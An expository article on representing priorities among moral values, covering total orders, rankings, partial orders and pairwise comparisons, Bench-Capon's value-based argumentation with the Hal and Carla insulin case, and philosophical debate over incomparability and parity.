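# How preferences over moral values are represented: total orders, partial orders, rankings and pairwise comparisons

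## What it means to put values in order

A value is a general standard, such as freedom, safety or fairness, by which people judge whether actions are good or bad. Most people hold several values and care about some more than others. To reason about these priorities, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have mostly written them down as a strict list from most to least important, a list with ties, an order that leaves some pairs of values unranked, or a table that compares two values at a time. Each form can represent some priorities but not others. A strict list can't show that someone cares equally about freedom and safety, and even a list with ties can't show that someone is unable to say how the two compare.

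A value applies across many situations, while a norm or an attitude usually concerns one particular action, object or situation. Honesty, in an example from the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), can matter at work, at school, in sport, in politics and among friends. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) makes order part of the concept of values. He argues that a person's values form a system of priorities, and that the trade-off among competing values guides behaviour, since almost any behaviour bears on more than one value. Schwartz adds that people are rarely conscious of this, and that values come to mind when an act would serve one and harm another. Someone asked to put freedom, safety and fairness in order for a survey may therefore be working out the order on the spot.

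### Values and options

Suppose a city with a crime problem must choose between a night-time curfew for everyone and a scheme that lets residents hire private guards. A resident could put things in order in three ways. She could order the values, and hold that freedom matters more than safety and safety more than fairness. She could order the two options by one value at a time. The guards are better for freedom, while the curfew is better for safety, and also for fairness because poor residents cannot pay for guards. Or she could order the options all things considered, and say which one the city should adopt.

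Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes abstract values from bearers of value, the particular things that have it, such as a policy or a career. Comparing two bearers usually requires naming the value by which they are compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes this as a three-part relation in which A is compared with B with respect to V. One career may be clearly better than another for financial stability, even though the two may not be comparable in the sense of purpose they bring.

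Some philosophers and economists call a preference based on one aspect a "partial preference" and a preference all things considered a "total preference", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) follows that usage. These terms can mislead because they are unrelated to partial and total orders. Someone who ranks ten policies by freedom alone, without ties, has a partial preference that is a total order.

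An order over values does not by itself determine which option is better. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) therefore models each value as a pair of functions. One function scores performing an action in a given context, from −1 to 1, and the other scores not performing it; the two scores cannot both be positive or both be negative. At the scene of a road accident, for example, benevolence gives a positive score to helping and a negative score to not helping. A value system is then a set of such values together with a preference relation over them. The functions are needed because people can use the same name for a value but disagree about which actions it supports. In the paper's example, two people both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership for self-defence and the other wants strict gun control.

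### Preferences, gaps and cycles

The basic notion is weak preference. Write A ≽ B for "A matters at least as much as B". Any two values then stand in one of four ways:

- A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. A comes strictly first, written A ≻ B.
- B ≽ A holds and A ≽ B does not. B comes strictly first, written B ≻ A.
- Both hold. The values tie, written A ~ B, and the person is indifferent between them.
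- Neither holds. The pair is unranked.

A preference relation is complete if, for every pair of values, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Economists commonly assume completeness, though philosophers dispute whether it holds for values. People can often choose without a complete ranking. For example, someone who prefers A to B, C, D and E can choose A without ranking the other four. Öztürk, Tsoukiàs and Vincke (2003), in *Preference Modelling*, write that the reasons a pair may go unranked include lack of information, ambiguity and conflicting considerations. They note that a person asked whether she prefers x to y may answer "I do not know" or "yes and no".

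A relation is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. Transitivity applies to ties as well as strict preferences, but it is easy to doubt for ties. If each of a thousand cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each cup ties with the next. Yet a person who dislikes sweet coffee prefers the first cup to the last. Similarly, someone might be indifferent between freedom and safety, and between safety and fairness, but still prefer freedom to fairness.

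A more serious failure is a cycle, such as freedom over safety, safety over fairness and fairness over freedom. No order can contain one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from a 1987 paper by Schumm to show how a sensible person could have cyclic preferences over options. Each of three boxes holds a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. The person prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and the other colours seem equal. Box 2 beats box 3 on green alone, and box 3 beats box 1 on blue alone. The cycle arises because small differences within each colour go unnoticed. The red ball in box 1 beats the one in box 2, for example, yet both seem equal to the one in box 3.

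The problem would remain even if preferences within each aspect were more orderly. Steedman and Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for combining single-aspect preferences into an overall preference can satisfy four plausible conditions and also yield a complete and transitive result. A resident may be able to rank curfews, guards and cameras consistently by freedom, by safety and by fairness, but still have no consistent overall ranking.

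The best-known argument that a rational person avoids cycles is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays again for B, and pays a third time to get A back. She now has the stamp she began with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the process. The argument assumes that the items can be traded along with money and that a preferred item is always worth some small payment. Abstract values such as freedom and fairness can't be traded this way, so the argument applies to them only through the options that people choose between. The philosopher Donald Davidson's defence of transitivity applies to values more directly. Davidson held that transitivity is part of the meaning of "preferred to", as it is of "longer than". On that view, a cycle among values is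 a sign that someone has misread the person's answers or that the answers did not express preferences.

### The kinds of order, counted for three values

Transitive orders come in four kinds, depending on whether they allow ties and whether they allow unranked pairs. Three values are enough to show how much each kind can express.

A total order allows neither. Any of the three values can come first and either of the remaining two second, which makes 6 possibilities.

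A ranking, or weak order, allows ties but no unranked pairs. Three values can be ranked in 13 ways: 6 total orders, 3 rankings with a tie for first place, 3 with a tie for last place and 1 in which all three values tie.

A partial order allows unranked pairs but no ties between distinct values. Three values have 19 possible partial orders: 6 total orders, 3 in which one value stands above two that are unranked relative to each other, 3 in which two such values stand above a third, 6 in which only one pair is ranked, and 1 in which nothing is ranked. Finch (2003) gives the same count in *Transitive Relations, Topologies and Partial Orders*.

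A preorder, sometimes called a quasi-order, allows both ties and unranked pairs. There are 29 possible preorders of three values. These include all the rankings and partial orders, plus 3 patterns in which two values tie and the third is unranked against both.

| Form | Ties | Unranked pairs | Cycles | Patterns for three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total order | no | no | no | 6 |
| Ranking (weak order) | yes | no | no | 13 |
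| Partial order | no | yes | no | 19 |
| Preorder | yes | yes | no | 29 |
| Yes-or-no comparisons | no | no | yes | 8 |
| Comparisons with four answers | yes | yes | yes | 64 |

The gap between 19 and 29 matters in practice because researchers often have only a list of strict preferences, which doesn't distinguish a tie from an unranked pair. Suppose one person's list puts freedom and safety above fairness but has no entry for freedom against safety. If she considers freedom and safety equally important, her priorities form a ranking. If she cannot compare them, her priorities form a partial order. A small improvement to either would decide her choice between them if they mattered equally to her, but might not if she could not compare them.

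Transitivity sometimes settles whether two values with no strict preference between them are tied or unranked. If the only entry on a list is freedom above safety, fairness cannot tie with either value. A tie with freedom would put fairness above safety, and a tie with safety would put freedom above fairness, but neither preference is on the list. Fairness must therefore be unranked against both. Of the 19 possible lists of strict preferences over three values, 12 fit exactly one preorder and 6 fit two. The empty list fits five, ranging from a tie among all three values to no comparison at all.

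### Comparing two values at a time

Three values make three pairs. If a researcher asks which value in each pair matters more and requires a choice, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of replies. Six of them are the total orders. The other two are cycles. In one, freedom matters more than safety, safety more than fairness, and fairness more than freedom. In the other, each of these preferences is reversed.

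A matrix with a row and a column for each value can hold richer answers. The cell in row A and column B contains 1 if A ≽ B and 0 if not. In the two cells for each pair of values, a 1 and a 0 mark a strict preference, two 1s a tie, and two 0s an unranked pair, which removes the ambiguity of the strict list. Three pairs with four possible answers each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 matrices. These include all 29 preorders, which is one reason for the view of Lera-Leri and colleagues that pairwise comparisons are the more general form.

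The other 35 matrices break transitivity. Some contain a cycle, while others only leave out a preference that transitivity implies. For example, a person might put freedom over safety and safety over fairness, but leave freedom against fairness blank. She has not contradicted herself, and an analyst who assumes transitivity could fill in freedom over fairness for her.

Three values are also too few to test well whether people are consistent. Someone who answered the three yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would produce a total order three times out of four. With ten values, the number in Schwartz's theory of basic values, there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible sets of yes-or-no answers, of which only 3,628,800 are total orders. Tossing a coin would then produce a total order about once in 9.7 million times. The number of looser forms grows even faster than the number of total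 orders. OEIS's *Fubini numbers*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives 102,247,563 rankings of ten items, and OEIS's *Number of different quasi-orders* gives almost 9 trillion preorders.

### Order and degree

All the forms above are ordinal, meaning they show which values rank above others but not by how much. Numbers can represent a ranking, but only their order matters. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for freedom, safety and fairness give the same ranking as scores of 100, 2 and 1.

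Saying how much more one value matters than another requires a scale with a unit. On an interval scale, such as Fahrenheit, differences are meaningful but ratios are not. As Chang points out, 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a meaningful zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. Saying that freedom matters twice as much as safety assumes a ratio scale for values, which is a far stronger claim than ranking freedom first. In Chang's view, two values can have a clear order of importance even if they share no common unit.

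Weights can change the decision even when the order stays the same. Suppose that in the city example the guards serve only freedom, while the curfew serves safety and fairness, and that each option's score is the sum of the weights of the values it serves. With weights of 0.6 for freedom, 0.3 for safety and 0.1 for fairness, the guards win by 0.6 to 0.4. If the weights are instead 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the curfew wins by 0.6 to 0.4, even though both sets of weights put freedom first, safety second and fairness third. Someone who has only the order must add a rule to reach a decision. Under one such rule, which philosophers call trumping, no amount of a lower value can outweigh a higher one, so the guards win whatever the weights.

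Giving each value a single number adds power but rules out unranked pairs and cycles, because any two numbers can be compared and their order is never circular. Adding up weighted scores also requires an independence assumption, roughly that the worth of some extra safety does not depend on how much freedom people already have. That is hard to believe of a city under permanent curfew, where people have very little freedom.

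Degrees can be assigned to pairs of values instead of single values. Öztürk and colleagues call the result a valued relation, in which each ordered pair gets a number, often between 0 and 1. For freedom over safety, the number might be the strength of one person's preference, the credibility of the statement that she has that preference, the share of people who put freedom first, or the number of times freedom came out ahead. These are easy to confuse in a table. If 70 per cent of a population puts freedom above safety, the share is 0.7 whether those people prefer freedom strongly or only slightly.

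Degrees of preference between pairs are also less constrained than weights. If freedom has twice the weight of safety, and safety three times the weight of fairness, then freedom must have six times the weight of fairness. A person who judges the three pairs separately may give the same ratios for the first two but say that freedom is four times as important as fairness.

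## Total orders: settling a moral dispute by ordering the values behind it

In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon proposed settling moral and legal disputes by ordering the values behind the arguments. Under his rule, an argument can withstand an objection that rests on a less important value. In one of his examples, one person wants to raise income tax to promote equality, and another objects that enterprise deserves a reward. Each may grant that the other has a point, but neither will give way because they rank equality and enterprise differently. Bench-Capon's method takes a person's ranking and works out which arguments that person should accept.

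### Arguments, attacks and audiences

Bench-Capon started from a 1995 model by Phan Minh Dung, in which each argument is just a point in a network and arrows show which arguments attack which. Dung's model cannot show that one argument is weightier than another. Bench-Capon added a set of values, ordered them by preference, and assigned each argument exactly one value, which accepting the argument would promote or protect. Later writers call this order an audience, because it belongs to the people a speaker is trying to persuade.

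The order determines which attacks succeed. Write val(A) for the value of argument A, and ≻ for the audience's strict preference. Then:

A defeats B if and only if A attacks B and it is not the case that val(B) ≻ val(A).

An attack fails only when its target rests on a more important value than the attacking argument, so an attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds.

A person can reasonably hold a set of arguments together if no member defeats another and the members defeat every outside argument that defeats one of them. Dung called such a set a preferred extension when nothing more can be added to it; a simpler name is "position". Under a total order, a position can be found mechanically by accepting every argument that no other argument defeats, discarding the arguments that these defeat, and repeating with whatever remains. Bench-Capon argued that a total order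 gives exactly one non-empty position, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

### Hal and Carla

Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he falls into a coma he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation? Bench-Capon took the case from Jules Coleman's book *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), and began with four arguments:

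- Necessity (life): a person may use someone else's property to save their own life.
- Compensation (property): anyone who infringes another person's property rights should compensate them.
- Poverty (life): Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty.
- Theft (property): starvation is not a recognised defence against theft, even of food.

The attacks form a circle, in which Compensation attacks Necessity, Poverty attacks Compensation, Theft attacks Poverty, and Necessity attacks Theft. Each attack is between an argument based on life and one based on property, so the order of these two values determines which arguments survive. If life ranks above property, Necessity and Poverty survive, and Hal owes Carla nothing. If property ranks higher, Compensation and Theft survive, and Hal is at fault if he cannot pay.

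Bench-Capon then added two arguments, both based on the value of life. Danger is the argument that Hal puts Carla's life at risk, since she may need the insulin when she gets home. Restraint is the argument that nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's. Danger attacks Necessity, which attacks Restraint, which attacks Poverty. Compensation now attacks Danger as well, because Hal would remove the threat to Carla by replacing what he took.

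| Argument | Value | Attacks | Life over property | Property over life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | life | Theft, Restraint | falls | falls |
| Compensation | property | Necessity, Danger | survives | survives |
| Poverty | life | Compensation | falls | falls |
| Theft | property | Poverty | survives | survives |
| Danger | life | Necessity | survives | falls |
| Restraint | life | Poverty | survives | survives |

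If life ranks above property, Compensation's attack on Danger fails, because Compensation rests on property and Danger rests on life. Danger has no other attacker, so it survives. Necessity also rests on life, so Danger defeats it. That leaves Theft and Restraint without an attacker, and both survive. Restraint then defeats Poverty, which also rests on life. Poverty was the only argument attacking Compensation, so Compensation survives too.

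If property is ranked above life, Compensation survives, because its only attacker is Poverty, which rests on life. Compensation then defeats both Necessity and Danger. Necessity could not have defeated Theft anyway, and with Necessity defeated, Restraint also survives. Theft and Restraint both defeat Poverty.

Compensation, Theft and Restraint survive under both orders, and Bench-Capon calls such arguments objectively acceptable. Danger is subjectively acceptable because it survives only if life is ranked first. Necessity and Poverty survive under neither order, which makes them indefensible. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it before Carla needs it.

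Someone who puts life first must still accept an argument from property, because the life-based arguments defeat one another. Danger defeats Necessity, which would otherwise defeat Restraint. Restraint then defeats Poverty, the only argument that could have defeated Compensation.

"Objectively" here means under every order of the values, given the arguments so far. The conclusion can still be disputed, and a change in the facts can overturn it. Suppose Carla is a pharmacist and not a diabetic. Danger then no longer applies, and if life comes first, Necessity and Poverty survive and Hal can take the insulin without compensating her. Bench-Capon noticed that the same reasoning would seem to let a starving person steal from anyone who wasn't also starving. He therefore added three arguments: some other diabetic may rely on Carla's stock, Carla has plenty, and Hal can't know that she has plenty.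 With these, Compensation survives under both orders again. A claim of fact, such as Carla having plenty of insulin, doesn't promote any value, so Bench-Capon gives it whichever value will let it defeat the argument it attacks.

### Why a total order was attractive

A total order decides every conflict between different values. If life and property are unranked in the four-argument version of Hal's case, all four attacks succeed and the dispute remains unsettled, because two positions hold up equally well, Necessity with Poverty and Compensation with Theft. Bench-Capon's formal definition allows values to go unranked, but his result that there is only one position depends on an order that ranks them.

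The method also helps two people find the source of their disagreement. If they accept the same arguments, attacks and facts but reach different conclusions about Hal, they must order life and property differently. They can also see which conclusions don't depend on that order, so they don't need to argue about the order to agree on those conclusions. Jieting Luo, John-Jules Meyer and Max Knobbout also used total orders over values in a 2017 paper on when agents in a multi-agent system are prone to opportunism.

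Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, define an audience more loosely, as a partial order, and call it "specific" if the order is total. But they define subjective and objective acceptance by specific audiences alone, and this restriction affects the result in one of their examples. Six arguments about a city development project rest on sustainability, economics and traffic, two on each. One of the traffic arguments has a single attacker, which rests on sustainability. That attacker survives only if traffic ranks above economics and economics above sustainability. By transitivity, traffic then ranks above sustainability, so the attack fails. The traffic argument therefore survives under all six total orders. If the audience ranks none of the three values, however, every attack succeeds and only the other traffic argument, which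 nothing attacks, survives.

Once the order is fixed, finding the position takes little computation. Checking every possible order can take much more, because the number of orders rises from two for two values to millions for ten. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether an argument survives under at least one order is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a suitable order if someone supplies it, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Deciding whether an argument survives under every order is co-NP-complete. A single order under which the argument falls is enough to show that it doesn't, and a computer can check that order quickly, but confirming that no such order exists can be hard.

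Dunne conjectured that both problems become easy if no value has more than two arguments. Kim and colleagues proved that they stay hard under this limit, even if only one attack in the network is between arguments with the same value. With at most two arguments per value, both problems can be solved in polynomial time if the arguments split into two groups with no attacks inside either group. A dispute over many values can therefore have objectively acceptable conclusions that are very hard to identify.

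### Combining several people's orders

Committee members may order values differently and still need one decision. In *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019) imagine three experts advising on a ban on diesel cars. Each expert gives a total order of four values, and the Borda rule gives a value one point for every value below it on each list. Economic viability gets 7 points, social fairness 5, environmental responsibility 4 and infrastructure efficiency 2. Under this collective order, the argument that the city can't afford extra costs defeats the proposal to subsidise electric cars for artisans. The objection that artisans can't afford to replace their diesel cars then stands, and it defeats the case for the ban.

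The experts could instead vote on each attack separately. In this example the majority's verdicts match the Borda result, but in general they may match no order at all. Suppose three people rank freedom, safety and fairness as follows:

- freedom, safety, fairness
- safety, fairness, freedom
- fairness, freedom, safety

Two of the three put freedom over safety, two put safety over fairness, and two put fairness over freedom, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule for combining people's orders of three or more values always returns a total order, respects unanimous preferences, and decides each pair of values only by how people rank that pair. Such a rule must copy one person's order. Lisowski and colleagues prove a matching result for rules that combine people's verdicts on attacks.

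### One value per argument, and no ties

Giving each argument a single value is difficult. Compensation appeals to property, but it attacks Danger because replacing the insulin would protect Carla's life. If the analyst labels Compensation "life" instead, its attack on Danger succeeds under both orders. Danger then goes from subjectively acceptable to indefensible, although nobody has changed their mind about life, property or the facts. Lisowski and colleagues concede that people in real disputes often disagree about which value an argument appeals to. They also cite work by Kaci and van der Torre in which an argument can have several values. This is more realistic, but the audience must then compare groups of values, and an order over single values does not by itself determine how.

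The ban on ties also has a drawback. Someone who cares equally about life and property must still put one of them first, and in the four-argument version that arbitrary choice decides whether Hal owes Carla anything. Allowing ties would represent this person's values more accurately, but it wouldn't settle the dispute. An attack fails only if the audience strictly prefers the target's value, so with a tie all four attacks succeed and the two rival positions return. The result is the same for someone who finds life and property incomparable, so the method can't distinguish equal values from incomparable ones. Other models allow ties. For example, *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) orders sets of values from most to least important, so that values in the same set can count equally.

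### How much life, and how much property?

The most serious difficulty is that an order over values ignores how much of each value is at stake. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney made this criticism of statements of importance in general. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, it is meaningless to say that minimising casualties is five times as important as minimising costs, but meaningful to say that avoiding one casualty is as desirable as saving five million dollars.

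That example concerns a ratio, but the objection applies equally to a plain order. In a 1999 book quoted in Parnell and Trainor's *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (2009), Keeney, John Hammond and Howard Raiffa argue that it makes no sense to call one objective more important than another without considering how much the available options differ on each. The same order, "life matters more than property", could mean that Hal's life matters more than a dose of insulin, which hardly anyone would deny. It could also mean that the slightest reduction in anyone's risk of death justifies any loss of property, which is a form of lexical priority that few people would accept on reflection.

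Decision analysts deal with this by asking people to compare swings, where a swing is the change from the worst available outcome to the best on one value. They ask whether the swing on life or the swing on property would be better, rather than whether life matters more than property. If the options differ by a one-in-a-million risk of death and the loss of a family's home, many people would choose to save the home, and they could do so without changing their minds about the importance of life.

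People's answers to abstract questions are a poor guide to what they would say about definite amounts. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, writes that people find it easy to call health more important than money without paying much attention to how much of either is involved. He cites a 1995 study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips of hypothetical car safety devices, in which people would pay on average only 20 per cent more for three times the reduction in risk (12 in 100,000 rather than 4 in 100,000). In another 1995 study, Fischer asked people to weigh salary against holidays in choosing a job. Doubling the range of holidays on offer, from a difference of 10 days to one of 20, did not increase the weight they gave to holidays. Keeney called this kind of insensitivity "the most common critical mistake". If people answer this way, an order obtained by asking about values in the abstract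 may not predict what they would choose once they know the amounts.

Some people, though, mean such statements literally. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, discusses what psychologists call protected values, which people refuse to trade against other values, especially money. Someone with a protected value may regard it as infinitely more important than others and think that one violation is as bad as a hundred. For that person, an order has a definite meaning even without amounts. But such people may still act as if they accept trade-offs. Gregory's examples include people who don't want to contribute to global warming but still drive to the corner shop, and are unhappy with themselves for it.

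A defender of Bench-Capon could reply that a particular dispute already fixes the amounts. In Hal's case, "life over property" might be short for "Hal's life over some of Carla's insulin". This makes the order meaningful, but it would then not apply to the next case. Even within one dispute, the stakes can differ between arguments that share a value. Hal is about to fall into a coma, while Carla might run short later. Both arguments are labelled "life", so Danger defeats Necessity however small the risk to Carla is. In the pharmacist version, the mere possibility that some unknown diabetic will need Carla's stock defeats Hal's claim. Keeney's criticism therefore applies to comparisons within a value as well as between values.

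One way to repair this is to make the values more specific. Life could be split into avoiding certain death, a serious risk of death and a slight risk of death, and property into avoiding the loss of a home, of a month's wages and of a few dollars. There are 20 ways to merge these lists into one total order that keep each list in order of seriousness, and only one of them ranks every life value above every property value. Most people would probably choose an order that puts certain death at the top and the loss of a home above a slight risk of death. Necessity could then withstand the attack from Danger if Hal faces certain death and Carla only a slight risk. But the analyst now has to order six values instead of two, and "avoiding the loss of a month's wages" is closer to an outcome that someone might choose or reject than to a general standard.

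The other repair is to keep the values general and record how far each action promotes or demotes them, as Abia and colleagues do with their scores from −1 to 1. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) likewise gives each value a current level of satisfaction, so that donating money raises an agent's level for generosity. These amounts don't always affect the choice, since one of the model's rules is to minimise the number of values whose level falls, regardless of how far each one falls. Amounts can affect a decision between life and property only if someone also specifies the trade-off between them, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines as how much more of one objective would make up for achieving less of another. For Hal and Carla, that means saying how large a loss of property is worth accepting to prevent a given risk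 of death, which a total order over the two values does not specify.

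## Partial orders: values that cannot be ranked against each other

Even after careful thought, a person may be unable to say how large a loss of property is worth accepting to prevent a given risk of death. A partial order can represent this because it can leave two values unranked. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps are real or only show that the person hasn't finished thinking. The best-known argument that they are real starts from a choice between two options, usually careers.

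### The small-improvement argument

In Ruth Chang's 1998 version of the argument, a rational person compares a career as a clarinettist with a career as a lawyer and judges that neither is better. If the clarinettist earned ten dollars more, that career would be better than the original clarinet career, but it seems reasonable to deny that it would be better than the legal career. If the two original careers had been equally good, ten dollars would have been enough to decide between them. In *The case for comparability* (2022), Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl trace the argument to Ronald de Sousa, who used it in 1974 against the assumption that preferences are complete, and credit Joseph Raz with the most influential version about value.

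C stands for the clarinet career, C+ for the same career with the raise, and L for the legal career. The symbol ≻ means "is better than", and ≽ means "is at least as good as".

1. Neither C ≻ L nor L ≻ C.
2. C+ ≻ C.
3. It is not the case that C+ ≻ L.
4. The relation ≽ is transitive.
5. Therefore C and L are not equally good, and the pair is unranked.

Suppose, for contradiction, that C and L were equally good. Since C+ ≽ C and C ≽ L, transitivity gives C+ ≽ L. By premise 3, C+ is not strictly better than L, so L ≽ C+. But C ≽ L and L ≽ C+ give C ≽ C+ by transitivity, which contradicts premise 2.

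Premise 2 is hard to deny because it follows from Strong Pareto, the principle that a thing is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. Hedden and Muñoz's *Dimensions of Value* defends this principle against recent counterexamples. Premises 1 and 3 are easier to doubt, because failing to see that one career is better is different from seeing that neither is. If two jars of coins look about equally full, someone who can't tell which holds more money still won't be able to tell after a friend drops a coin into one of them, yet the two sums are comparable. The argument therefore requires a person who has thought about the careers and concluded that neither is better, not just someone who doesn't know.

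Nobody can add ten dollars to freedom or safety in the abstract, so the argument bears on values indirectly, through the weights people give them. Suppose the clarinet career scores 8 for fulfilment and 4 for security, while the legal career scores 5 and 7. A person who gives each value half the weight scores both careers at 6, and a raise worth 0.1 points of security puts the clarinet ahead. If she will say only that fulfilment deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, law wins by 6.2 to 5.6 at 40 per cent, and the clarinet wins by 6.4 to 5.8 at 60 per cent. The raise changes neither result, and the clarinet would win across the whole range only if its security score rose by more than a full point. On this view, someone who isn't swayed by a small improvement has no exact rate of exchange between fulfilment and security.

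### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Raz accepted the conclusion. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he treated the pattern in premises 1 to 3 as the mark of incommensurability. Neither option is better than the other, yet a third option could be better than one of them without being better than both. On his view, either career is then reasonable, and the person simply chooses. Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "incommensurable" only for values that lack a common cardinal scale. It calls two things incomparable if no positive relation holds between them, where a positive relation specifies how they compare, not just how they don't.

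Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but denies that they are incomparable. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) argued that bearers of value are never incomparable, and that they can compare in more ways than people usually suppose. In a 2002 paper she supported this by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. Chang imagined improving Talentlessi in small steps, always in the same respect, until he was about as good as Michelangelo. She held that no single step could make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Since neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, she concluded that a fourth relation must hold between them, which she called being "on a par".

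Chang's premise about small steps resembles the premise that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, which leads to the absurd result that a single grain is a heap. She replied that the two cases differ, but critics suspect that vagueness explains both. Even if parity exists, a partial order can't distinguish it from incomparability, because neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds in either case. Recording the difference requires an extra symbol.

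John Broome argued in 1997 that such cases arise because "better than" is vague. Suppose a legal career is compared with a series of clarinet careers, each paid slightly more than the last. The legal career is better than the worst-paid clarinet careers and worse than the best-paid ones, with a zone of hard cases in between. Raz holds that in this zone it is false that either career is better, while Broome holds that it is indeterminate, just as it is indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

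Broome argued that the two accounts can't be combined. He relied on his collapsing principle, which Dorr and colleagues state as follows: if y is not better than x, and it is not determinately false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. If a zone of true incomparability had blurred edges, then at a salary on the upper edge, the law would not be better, and it would be indeterminate whether the clarinet was. But the principle implies that the clarinet would be better, which contradicts the indeterminacy. A zone of incomparability must therefore have sharp edges, which is hard to believe when neighbouring salaries differ by only ten dollars.

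Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls the collapsing principle dubious, and Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is currently indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. But the statue is not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is indeterminate whether the two together are heavier than the statue, so the principle also implies that they are heavier. The statue would then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is false. Vagueness might still be the right explanation, but this argument does not prove it.

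Wlodek Rabinowicz derives relations between values from the preferences that it is permissible to hold. In his 2008 model, one option is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. Two options are equally good if everyone ought to be indifferent between them, and on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. Some permissible preference orders rank the legal career above both clarinet careers and some rank it below both, but all rank the better-paid clarinet career above the worse-paid one. The better-paid clarinet career is therefore better than the worse-paid one, and the legal career is on a par with each of them. A person comparing two options can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or neither prefer one nor be indifferent. Any combination of these four attitudes may be permissible as long as at least one is, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations.

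One of the fifteen cases breaks the usual link between "at least as good" and "better". In this case, a person may prefer A to B or be indifferent between them, but no other attitude is permissible. Under Rabinowicz's definitions, A is then at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as A, yet A is not better than B because nobody is required to prefer it. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result, while Dorr and colleagues take it as a reason to reject the model.

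### The case for completeness

Dorr and colleagues argue that no two things are incomparable. On their principle, if two things can be assessed for a quality, then one has at least as much of it as the other. This covers every comparative expression, from "taller" to "more just". It does not cover comparing the height of the Eiffel Tower with that of the square root of two, because a number cannot be assessed for height.

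They appeal first to ordinary reasoning. When people are told that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, they infer that Kyle's is better. This inference seems valid, but it wouldn't be if papers could be incomparable. An opponent might answer that anyone who uses "better" assumes the papers are comparable. But a teacher can sensibly say that Taylor will get only an A− even if her paper is better than Kyle's. Nobody would object that the teacher had assumed the papers could be compared, even if one is better written and the other more accurate.

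Their other main argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, by which anything good is better than anything that isn't. Suppose that for any two clarinet careers ten dollars apart, some legal career is incomparable with both. Somewhere in the series of clarinet careers, one that isn't good must be followed by one that is. If the legal career for that pair is good, it is better than the first clarinet career, and if it isn't good, the second clarinet career is better than it. Either way it is comparable with one of them, which contradicts the supposition.

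A believer in incomparability can reply that the gaps stop at the border between good careers and the rest. But nothing in the small-improvement argument suggests such a border, and similar reasoning would require others at "very good", "extremely good" and wherever else people draw a line. The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity, as Johan Gustafsson did in 2020. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) defends the possibility of incomparable values by answering the arguments based on Strong Monotonicity. The drawback of rejecting it is having to accept that one career can be good and another not good without the first being better.

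Dorr and colleagues treat apparent incomparability as a borderline case of the vague word "better". On their account, either one of the careers is better or they are equally good, though it may be indeterminate which, so premises 1 to 3 can't all be true. This is a view about what "better" means, and partial orders can still be used to record people's judgements. Someone may have no view about how freedom compares with safety even if one of them does matter more, and a researcher who ranks the two for her attributes to her a judgement she hasn't made.

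### Choosing when some pairs are unranked

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two meanings of "best". An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. With complete and transitive preferences, the two coincide. With a partial order, an option can be maximal without being optimal. Among the original clarinet career (C), the same career with a raise (C+) and the legal career (L), both C+ and L are maximal because no alternative is better than either. Neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. C is not maximal, because C+ is better.

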